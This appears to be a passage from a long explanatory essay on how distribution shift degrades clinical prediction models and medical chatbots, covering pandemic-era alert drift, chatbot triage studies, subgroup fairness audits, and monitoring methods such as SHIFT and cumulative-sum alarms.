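The actual fall was 2.2 points, from 13.2% to 11.0%. Most of the rest came from lower scores among patients who had tests, perhaps because they had fewer tests. Remote appointments alone account for little of the fall, since their average score was only about a point below that of in-person appointments.

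The way the researchers selected patients may exaggerate the drop in the true positive rate. They compared people who appeared in only one of the two periods. The later group were mostly new to the clinics, so the algorithm had only short records for them, whereas the earlier group included people already in treatment. Using a random appointment instead of the first one reduces this problem, and the true positive rate still fell from 71.5% to 59.8%.

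The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. An algorithm can miss many more cases without a marked decline in either measure. If every score falls but the order of patients does not change, AUC stays the same while fewer patients reach the 10% threshold. Average calibration can also look steady if scores and deaths fall by similar proportions. Here, the average score fell by 17% and the death rate across appointments fell by 14%, from 7.4% to 6.4%.

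A clinic that monitored only AUC and calibration could therefore have overlooked the problem unless clinicians noticed that fewer prompts were arriving, during months when much else about their work had changed. Some patients whose prompts were missed may still have had a conversation, because clinicians can start one themselves, but the study did not count conversations. A patient who would have had a conversation only after a prompt may have no later chance to have one.

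Scores began to recover toward the end of 2020. Parikh and colleagues recommend considering retraining with pandemic data, but a model trained only on data from the middle of 2020 would have learned from a testing pattern that was already ending.

### A steady number of flags

The number of flags can also stay the same while fewer of them are correct. The VA uses a model to rank more than five million veterans by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and treats the top 10% as high-risk. The model flags the same share of veterans however much the population changes, so staff never face a surge in alerts like Michigan's.

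*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found that precision fell from 18.3% for scores calculated in December 2016 to 14.3% for those from December 2020, with about 18,000 more veterans wrongly placed in the high-risk group. When the share of veterans flagged is fixed, precision depends only on the true positive rate and prevalence. The true positive rate was about 48% in both years, but prevalence, the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died, fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which explains nearly all of the decline in precision. Lower prevalence doesn't necessarily mean veterans were healthier, since a flagged veteran who avoided hospital because of the pandemic would count as a false positive even if they needed care.

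The VA also tracks what share of its high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. This share barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the share who survived the 90 days without being hospitalized rose from 61% to 69%. A manager who saw only the stable first figure would not have known that it now described a different group of patients.

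AUC remained stable here, so again it did not reveal the problem. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found a similar result for models that predict death after surgery at one center. The trade-off between precision and the share of deaths found became drastically worse, while AUC hardly changed in one type of model. Only about 1% of the patients died, so a modest rise in the false positive rate could make false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

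### Alerts at new sites and in later years

Moving an alert to another hospital can cause the same problems without a pandemic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations of five Epic models, including the sepsis model, and found that AUC was lower and more variable than the company had reported. Each hospital can tune Epic's newer sepsis model to its own patients, but the model still performed differently across the four health systems in the 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues. They recommend that hospitals test the model locally and find ways to silence some of its alerts.

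Silencing repeat alerts for the same patient would spare staff some work, but it would not have prevented the overload in the worked example, which counts each patient once. In the evaluation that supplied the example's figures, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a hospital stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later in the stay. Most of the extra alerts from a sudden change in who arrives would therefore come at the start of the stay, when staff know least about the patient.

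Other models have held up well. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* examined a tool that helps doctors decide when to test blood for bacteria. From October 2021 to September 2022, the tool's AUC averaged 0.78, close to its AUC in the original tests. The researchers found no sign of drift, although the study period included 328 COVID-19 patients and the training data contained none.

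*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports stable results through September 2025 for an alert in live use. Its most urgent alerts were correct 60% of the time, compared with 16% for NEWS2, a standard score based on vital signs, although NEWS2 found more of the patients who deteriorated. Both studies began after the first wave, so they show that a model can stay reliable through ordinary change, but not that it would have remained reliable in the spring of 2020.

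### Which patients bore the errors

Nobody has published how errors in the pandemic's best-known model failure were distributed across patient groups. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis alert counts by hospital size, but not by patients' age, sex or race. The 2022 preprint on the cancer model shows that the racial mix of appointments was stable, but it gives the true positive rate only for all patients combined. The VA study's main results also combine all veterans.

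*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 22 prominent articles on COVID-19 prediction models and 23 on cardiovascular ones, and none evaluated a fairness metric. Sometimes the data needed for such an evaluation do not exist. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* could not compare forecasts with actual cases for each racial group because many counties had not collected complete figures. It instead tested whether errors were related to a county's racial makeup, which cannot show which racial groups' cases a forecast missed within a county.

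Unequal effects were possible in both of the main cases. In the sepsis example, the model flags 12.4% of ordinary patients without sepsis and 50% of COVID-19 patients, so

false positive rate = 12.4% + 37.6% × share with COVID-19

If COVID-19 patients make up 10% of one group's patients without bacterial sepsis and 30% of another's, the alert's false positive rates are 16% and 24%. The true positive rate is the same in both groups, but if staff start to distrust alerts for the second group, its members with sepsis may wait longer for treatment.

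Missed tests could have caused the cancer model to miss more dying patients in one group than in another. Suppose the model flags 65% of dying patients who have had tests and 5% of those who have not. If 10% of dying patients in each of two groups have had no tests, its true positive rate is 59% in both. If that share rises to 15% in one group and 30% in the other, the rates fall to 56% and 47%. A hospital could check for this by comparing testing rates between groups, without waiting to learn who died.

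Studies that compare a model's performance across demographic groups often have too little data to give a clear answer. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* found no greater prediction error for women or for non-white or Hispanic patients in its sepsis model. *P-WIN deployment*, a study of an alert in a children's intensive care unit, also concludes that its model was fair across demographic groups. But the model caught 83% of critical events among white children and 57% among Black children. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the true rate for Black children could plausibly lie between 33% and 81%. That range is compatible both with equal performance and with a model that misses two thirds of critical events among Black children.

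## Chatbot advice to users unlike those in the tests

A hospital alert uses data from a medical record, but a chatbot often has only what the user types. Researchers mostly test chatbots on case descriptions written by clinicians, which give the relevant facts in textbook order. Users rarely write like that. This difference is mainly a covariate shift, because the illnesses are the same but their descriptions differ. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

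The best models of 2026 handle unusual wording well as long as the message contains the facts a doctor would need, but messages that leave out some of those facts are a bigger problem.

### What users leave out

For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a short, vague message. In one, a patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and abnormal breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs emergency treatment. In July 2026 the researchers gave the cases to OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

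In 9 of the 12 pairings of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models gave the vomiting patient advice suited to food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. They were more careful with a patient who wrote "chest hurt", and began with warning signs and questions. Their caution seems to depend on how alarming the first message sounds, which is a poor guide when patients do not know which of their symptoms matter.

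Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask about urgency before giving advice. Premature advice fell from 9 pairings to none, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. It is uncertain how much harm the models would do by giving advice first. Even without the instruction, they corrected dangerous plans, such as sleeping it off, in 8 of 9 cases once the patient mentioned them, but a patient who stopped reading after the first reply would have missed the correction. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the counts do not show how often it occurs, and four patients are too few to reveal a difference between demographic groups.

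In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used older models to measure what happens when real people decide what to tell a chatbot. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain between August and October 2024. Each participant acted out medical scenarios, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

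| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The first two rows differ by 18 to 32 points. This is the loss from distribution shift, since the models and illnesses were the same and only the messages had changed. A second loss came after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, but participants named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones.

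Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. They also describe two people who told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. That may explain the different advice, which the researchers present as inconsistency.

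Most of the errors in choosing a level of care were present before any shift. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, and people using them did so in at most 44.2%. An ordinary test would therefore have shown an error rate of 44%, and human use added about 12 points. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The article reports results by sex only in a supplement and draws no conclusions about subgroups.

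When Bean and colleagues had a second model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real ones and named the right condition in different scenarios. Studies that rely on simulated patients to find such problems therefore deserve some caution.

Making the chatbot ask questions seems to recover part of the loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information over several turns. Clinicians evaluated 517 conversations with users who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. In these, the four versions that asked for more information were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led one at including that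 diagnosis among five candidates. Versions with standard medical questions reached 77.5% and versions that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

Breda and colleagues also tested the system on 1,509 people from a general survey panel, who had a very different mix of illnesses. A language model scored the system's accuracy at 72.6% for this group, compared with 77.7% for the 1,228 Fitbit users who had reported a diagnosis, so the system kept most of its accuracy. Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, these people described their own symptoms, which may be easier than remembering a script. However, the comparison relies on self-reported diagnoses, and an accurate list of diagnoses does not guarantee good advice on how urgently to seek care. The main results compare the age and gender of the samples but do not give accuracy by age or gender.

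### How the test format changes the result

Test results can also be misleading because the tests require answers in a form that no user would request. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, a study published in February 2026 found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The patient's race, gender and barriers to getting care had no significant effect on the recommendation. Playing down the symptoms affected it strongly, with an odds ratio of 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of a changed recommendation to about 57%.

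*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 52% comes from four case descriptions, each in 16 versions. The prompts in the study that produced this figure also forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave all 60 of that study's basic cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording and the form of the answer separately, without changing the medical facts.

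| Message and answer | Right urgency, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Patient-style wording did not worsen results overall when the models still answered with a letter. Most of the apparent failures in emergencies arose when the models answered in sentences. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all six models' answers into letters. Every free-text answer that counted as not urgent enough had recommended same-day care, which the scale recorded as care within 24 to 48 hours.

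The answer format can also have the opposite effect. Given a different description of an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Both Claude models in that test were right every time in both formats.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health and used only one of the 16 versions of each case, so their results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. But the results do show why a comparison of test prompts with users' messages has to keep the form of the answer the same, because otherwise a change in scoring can look like harm from distribution shift.

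### Rewording without new facts

Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested whether current models diagnose a patient differently because of how the patient writes. The study took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and rewrote each in six styles, including very polite, anxious, poorly educated and dialectal, while keeping a fixed list of medical facts. Eight models diagnosed every version three times in both Chinese and English:

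400 cases × 6 styles × 2 languages × 8 models × 3 runs = 115,200 answers

In Chinese, accuracy across the six styles ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The largest change from the neutral wording in any of the five main models was 2.67 percentage points, or about 11 of the 400 patients. The English results were equally stable.

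The test was easy for the best models, since most cases were common conditions and accuracy was already close to 100%. Xia also found that the full answers were equally similar across styles, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the measure counts shared words or pairs of characters. Even two answers by the same model to the same message score only about 0.64 out of 1, and that much variation could easily hide a change from "see a doctor" to "go to the emergency department".

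Earlier models did change their advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took patients' questions from an online forum and a set of cancer cases and altered each in nine ways, such as adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or dramatic language. They then checked whether GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med still gave the same advice on managing at home, visiting a clinician and having tests. Since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions, they subtracted the changes that occurred anyway:

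effect of rewording = share of advice that changes after rewording − share that changes when the model gets the original again

The effect averaged 7.3 points for advice on managing at home. Typos changed 7.0% of the recommendations beyond the normal variation, extra spaces 6.4% and dramatic language 12.9%. The models also became more likely to tell patients who needed care to stay at home, by 4.1 points on average. Overall accuracy did not change, so other recommendations must have improved by about as much. The researchers say their results show that the advice is unstable, but not that any particular change will reliably make it worse.

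A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the gender and tone of the messages and also classified the models' answers. If it accidentally altered a medical fact, a change in the advice could have been justified. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, addressed this problem by having physicians judge original and rewritten cases, with no physician seeing two versions of the same one. They then looked only at cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

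| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Tests or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

This selection makes it less likely that a rewrite changed the medical case, but it also makes the physicians seem more consistent than they are, because it excludes cases where their majority answer changed. The differences between models are more informative. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original messages, but its answers hardly changed on two of the three questions, so a model's score on tidy cases does not predict how stable its advice will be.

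The two studies also found different harms. The 2025 study focuses on patients who lose care they need, while most of the models in the 2026 study recommended too much care, and rewording often increased this tendency. A hospital using such a model could therefore see delayed treatment or many more needless visits, depending on the model and how patients write.

Xia found no effect and suggests that this is because wording matters mainly in conversation, where it can influence what the chatbot asks next. That cannot be the whole explanation, since both studies by Gourabathina and colleagues found effects with single messages. Improvements in models may also play a part, as the models in those two studies are much older than GPT-6.2 Astra. But even Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was about 64% accurate in Xia's test, showed no significant difference between styles. The task may matter more,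 because a diagnosis can stay the same while the advice about urgency changes.

### Gender gaps before and after rewording

The 2025 study also found that the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men after the researchers inserted extra spaces. With most of the rewrites, women were more likely than men to have their advice on whether to see a clinician changed, and more likely to have a recommended visit wrongly removed.

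Part of the difference between the sexes was present without rewording. In a separate test, Gourabathina and colleagues had the same four models diagnose 1,333 cases, most of them based on medical exam questions. Each of seven rewrites lowered accuracy, by about 7 points on average. When a model was less accurate for one sex on the original cases, it tended to remain so on the rewritten ones. Distribution shift therefore lowered accuracy for everyone, but an ordinary test that reported results by sex would have revealed much of the gap.

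Changing only the patient's stated gender also altered some of the advice. This bias does not require a distribution shift. Test sets already include women and men, and a developer can test for this bias by swapping the gender in any case where it has no medical relevance. Removing gender from the text did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the remaining text, they still found differences in advice between patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men.

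### Dialects and less-resourced languages

Language can make a larger difference than style. *HealMed* (2026) compared models' medical accuracy in English and eight other languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged 79% to 84%, while no open or medically specialized model averaged more than 60%. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open and specialized models overall, was 21.7 points less accurate in these three languages than in languages with more training data, such as Spanish and Japanese. For three medically specialized models, the gap was 14 to 21 points.

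Whether this counts as harm from shift depends on what the developer tested. A clinic in Kenya that chose a model by its English score would see a large drop in accuracy when patients wrote in Swahili. But the model has this weakness from the first day, and a test in Swahili would reveal it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how dangerous the extra mistakes are, and a wrong answer about a drug dose may do much more harm than one about the name of a rash.

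Dialects of English are harder to test because researchers often produce the dialect artificially. For example, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) had GPT-5 nano translate health questions into African American English, turning "I have had tremors for a week" into "I been having tremors for a week". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that such translations underestimate the effect of real dialect. In its tests on real posts by speakers of the dialect, five of six models preferred a continuation in standard English to an equally valid one in the dialect. This preference does not by itself mean that the models give these speakers worse medical advice.

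In real messages, speakers of two dialects may also ask about different illnesses, so a gap in the quality of answers could come from the illness instead of the dialect. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) studies how well search systems match health questions with doctors' answers. To address this problem, it uses both artificial pairs of questions, which isolate the dialect, and real questions, which reflect how people write.

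Xia's dialect results have the same weakness as results from other artificial translations. The Chinese versions used dialect words and regional word order. English has no close equivalent for these, so the English versions used slang, incomplete sentences and regional expressions. The imaginary patients also couldn't leave anything out, because the list of facts was fixed.

Patients with less education or less fluent English may well mention different facts. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical conversations with different patient characters, limited language skills lowered diagnostic accuracy substantially, while emotional tone had only a modest effect. One character with low literacy talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested general stomach and bowel problems. A more literate version of the same patient emphasized rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model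 to ask the key question about breathlessness when lying down or at night. The two versions gave the model different facts as well as different wording, so this result is compatible with Xia's.

A chatbot that handles every style equally well could therefore still serve some groups worse, just as the hospital's model missed more cases in group B once atypical patients became common there. Suppose the chatbot recognizes 90% of emergencies described in complete messages and 50% of those described in incomplete ones. If 20% of one group's emergency messages and 50% of another's are incomplete, it recognizes 82% of the first group's emergencies and 70% of the second's.

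An audit that gave the chatbot complete messages from both groups would find no gap, although the chatbot would miss 12 more of every 100 emergencies in the second group. These numbers are invented, but Bean and colleagues found that about half of first messages were incomplete, which suggests that the problem could be large if groups differ in what they leave out.

### Risks that build up over a conversation

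A few extra turns of conversation do not seem to make medical advice much worse. In *MedRoundsQA*, longer interviews kept the models' questions more relevant at first, but diagnostic accuracy barely improved beyond a short interview. In a 2025 diagnostic test by Gourabathina and colleagues, rewording lowered accuracy by 7.6 points in conversations with several turns and by 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once. This gives little support for their conclusion that conversation amplifies the harm from rewording.

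These consultations are short compared with the conversations that some people have with a chatbot about their lives. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or an intention to harm someone. This is an outcome shift for a safeguard that checks one message at a time, because the same message now goes with a higher chance of harm, and tests that use single messages cannot detect the change.

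OpenAI made two changes. It trained its models to recognize warning signs that emerge gradually, so that they can calm the situation, refuse dangerous details or direct the user to help. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier conversations that a model can use for a limited time if a serious risk arises. In OpenAI's own tests with difficult cases, the improvements in safe responses were:

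| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of responses or from 60% to 90%, so the figures do not show how often the model still handles dangerous situations badly. OpenAI also reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that the added caution did not make everyday conversations worse.

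The post does not compare short conversations with long ones, so it cannot show how quickly safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. It also gives no results by age, sex or language. A model that has learned to recognize gradual signs of distress in standard English may still miss them in users who express distress differently, and the average improvement would not show this.

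## Finding and repairing a decline in one group

A drop in a model's average accuracy doesn't show which users it affects or what caused it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for investigating both.

### Splitting a decline into two parts

SHIFT compares a model's errors in two settings, such as an old hospital and a new one. It splits each group's change in error rate into two parts:

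covariate part = old error rates on the new mix of cases − old error rates on the old mix

outcome part = new error rates on the new mix − old error rates on the new mix

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of a group's simple cases and 30% of its complex ones. At the old hospital, 80% of the group's cases are simple, so the error rate is 14%. At the new hospital, only half are simple, and the model is wrong about 10% of the simple cases and 40% of the complex ones, or 25% overall. The old error rates applied to the new mix would give 20%, so the covariate part of the increase is 6 points and the outcome part is 5. The 6 points come from a weakness the model already had on complex cases. The other 5 come from a change in the link between inputs and outcome for those cases, which the model can learn only from new outcomes.

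The user first chooses the smallest group worth checking, such as 5% of the population, and the largest decline they would tolerate. SHIFT then tests each part separately for any group above that size whose decline exceeds the limit, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. For the outcome part, Singh and colleagues use some of the data to estimate how much each person's chance of a wrong prediction has risen. They put everyone whose estimated rise exceeds the limit into a candidate group, then measure that group's decline on the rest of the data. Measuring it on the same records would be circular, because some people would be in the group only through bad luck in those records.

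If a group has declined too far, the researchers run a second round of tests to find the variables responsible. For each set of variables, they test whether a hypothetical shift in only those variables would account for the decline in every sizable group. Any set that passes is a possible explanation for a person to investigate. With little data, the test can rule out few explanations, so a long list may reflect a small sample rather than many causes.

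A small sample can also make the decline itself hard to detect. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, detected an outcome shift confined to one group in 56% of trials. Two general tests for distribution shift detected it in 26% and 6%.

### Health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network on 3,166 census records from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to 12,000 records from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in the group that the outcome test identified, which made up half of the Louisiana data. The second round of tests linked the decline to demographic variables.

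The researchers then compared two repairs. A general update retrained the model for everyone on all variables, while a targeted update changed it only for the affected group and only with respect to the demographic variables. The AUC of each model, with its 95% interval, was:

| | All of Louisiana | Group the original model served badly | Group the general update served badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 (0.67–0.71) | 0.59 (0.55–0.62) | not reported |
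| General update | 0.73 (0.71–0.75) | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | 0.42 (0.25–0.59) |
| Targeted update | 0.75 (0.73–0.77) | 0.68 (0.64–0.70) | 0.66 (0.47–0.84) |

Both updates produced about the same improvement for the group that the original model had served badly. The main evidence for the targeted update is in the last column, where the general update ranked people worse than chance. But the intervals there are very wide and overlap. The researchers also chose that group because the general update did badly in it, which biases the comparison in favor of the targeted update. The result suggests that retraining for everyone can harm a group that nobody was monitoring, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

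### A variable that two hospitals counted differently

In the other case, Singh and colleagues trained a model at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions, then moved it to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in one group, which made up 42% of the new hospital's patients.

The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the covariate and the outcome parts of the decline. When one variable appears in both, its definition may have changed. The researchers checked and found that the hospitals had extracted the data differently. After this difference was corrected, the test for covariate shift no longer detected a significant decline in any group.

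To make this repair, someone had to read the extraction procedure, because the tests could only show where to look. The repair didn't require a new model or a decision about which fairness measure to use. Retraining the model instead might have restored its accuracy but left the faulty variable in place.

Automated diagnosis is less helpful if the auditor gives it the wrong variables. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a clinical audit tool on artificial patients with 16 diseases. One part of the tool is designed to determine whether a gap comes from misleading inputs or from badly recorded outcomes. When the researchers specified which inputs could be misleading, it was right in all 144 cases. When they gave it unrelated inputs instead, it identified none of 48 cases of misleading inputs and reported no material disparity in 36 of them. SHIFT can't test unrecorded variables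 either, but it can report that none of the candidates explains the decline.

### An alarm that adds up small excesses

SHIFT compares two settings, whereas a model in daily use needs repeated checks. An alarm that sounds only when one month's gap is very large will miss a gap that stays moderately large for a year. A *cumulative-sum* alarm, often called CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running total:

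new total = old total + gap − target − slack

If the result is negative, the total returns to zero. The slack is a small allowance that stops trivial excesses from accumulating.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses a target of 10 percentage points and a slack of 1 point, and the alarm sounds when the total passes 10. With invented monthly gaps, it works like this:

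| Month | Gap | Gap minus 11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | +5 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | +3 | 11 |

The alarm sounds in the fifth month, although no single month looks unusual. A lower alarm threshold would have caught the problem sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off in KAISEN. They followed the equalized-odds gap between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The gap was calculated for each batch of 1,200 patients, and after 20 batches the simulation began to suppress correct detections in the less well insured group. Sixteen diseases and three simulated populations gave 48 runs:

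| Alarm level, as a multiple of normal variation | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | one per 10 batches |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | one per 21 batches |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | one per 52 batches |

A hospital with 1,200 patients a month would get a false alarm every ten months at the lowest level and about every four years at the highest. Compared with the lowest level, the highest would delay a true alarm by about six weeks and miss a few more shifts. Watching more groups makes false alarms more frequent. If the hospital ran ten such alarms and their errors were unrelated, even the highest level would produce a false alarm about every five months.

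The averages don't show how much the errors differed between the three simulated populations. At the middle level, one population had all 27 false alarms, and another had seven of the eight missed shifts. The tool sets its alarm level according to how much the gap varies at first, so a population with noisy early data got a high level that real shifts often didn't reach. A hospital therefore can't safely copy an alarm level from elsewhere, or keep its own after its patients have changed.

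### Twenty-one models under a simulated shift

Narla tested the cumulative-sum alarm on 21 combinations of model and dataset, from fields such as lending, criminal justice and law school admissions. Narla first set a separate threshold for each group in each model to reduce the demographic parity gap, then simulated a shift that moved the gap 60% of the way back to its original size.

Nine combinations set off the alarm within two steps of launch, before any shift, because the thresholds had not brought the gap below 10 points. Five met the target at launch and set off the alarm seven or eight steps into the shift. The other seven never set it off.

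The absence of an alarm was correct for six of those seven models. Their gaps had been below 10 points even before the thresholds were applied, so moving back toward the original gap could not breach the target. The seventh, a model of student performance, should have triggered an alarm because its gap rose from 1 point to about 13, but the simulation ended before enough excess had accumulated.

All five detections used the same law school data, so they are weaker evidence than detections on five different datasets would be. Narla also fixed the size of every shift in advance and did not observe any model in real use. The test shows that the alarm can distinguish a repair that never worked from one that stopped working, but it does not show how often either happens in practice.

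### How many patients a small group needs

Before trusting a quiet alarm, an auditor should calculate the smallest gap that the data could reveal. For true positive rates, Roy and colleagues use

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true positive rate and n is the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

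Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, 10% of whom belong to a minority group, and 5% of patients in every group have a disease. The minority group then has only 50 sick patients a year. If the model normally catches 80% of cases,

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.22

The model could begin to miss 42% of the group's cases instead of 20% before one year of data would reliably show it. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect:

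| Gap | Sick patients needed in the group | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 50 | 1 |
| 10 points | 251 | 5 |
| 5 points | 1,004 | 20 |

The formula assumes that the comparison group is equally small. If that group is large enough for its rate to be known almost exactly, the hospital needs about half as many patients, but a 5-point gap would still take ten years to detect. Pooling records from several hospitals would be faster, although differences between hospitals can then look like differences between groups, as they did in the chest X-ray audits.

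In KAISEN, the average gap between age groups was 11 points, but it was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. With the age data available, the tests could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so they could not show that the model treated age groups equally.

Very small groups can also produce large gaps by chance. One of Narla's criminal justice models had an equalized-odds gap of 100 points, the largest possible, on test data that included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 30 points. A minimum group size makes the measurement more stable, but then nobody checks how the model treats the people left out. Reviewing their cases one by one may be more useful than calculating a rate.

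### Groups that nobody named or recorded

An auditor who compares women with men and older with younger patients may overlook a problem that affects only older women with low blood pressure. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree" for finding such groups. The method orders patients by one trait at a time and compares a group's share of actual outcomes with its share of predicted ones. If patients over 75 account for half of all deaths but only 40% of predicted deaths, the model underestimates their risk relative to everyone else's. The method splits the patients at the largest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, then repeats the search within each part.

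Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models that predict death after a heart attack. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently linked to differences in the models' performance. To find out whether a shift had caused such differences, an auditor would have to run the method on data from before and after the shift.

This version of the test compares shares, so it cannot detect an error that affects everyone in the same proportion. For example, a model that predicted twice the true risk for every patient would pass. Much of the overprediction in the Chicago arrest models was this kind of error, so an auditor would also need an ordinary calibration check.

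None of this helps if the records do not include the relevant trait. An auditor can guess it from other information, such as names or addresses, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another, equally large group, and the auditor assigns 80% of people to the correct group. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured rates are

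0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

The audit would report a 12-point gap instead of 20. Asking a sample of patients for their group membership could give a more accurate figure than guessing it for every patient, although a small sample would again make smaller gaps hard to detect.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

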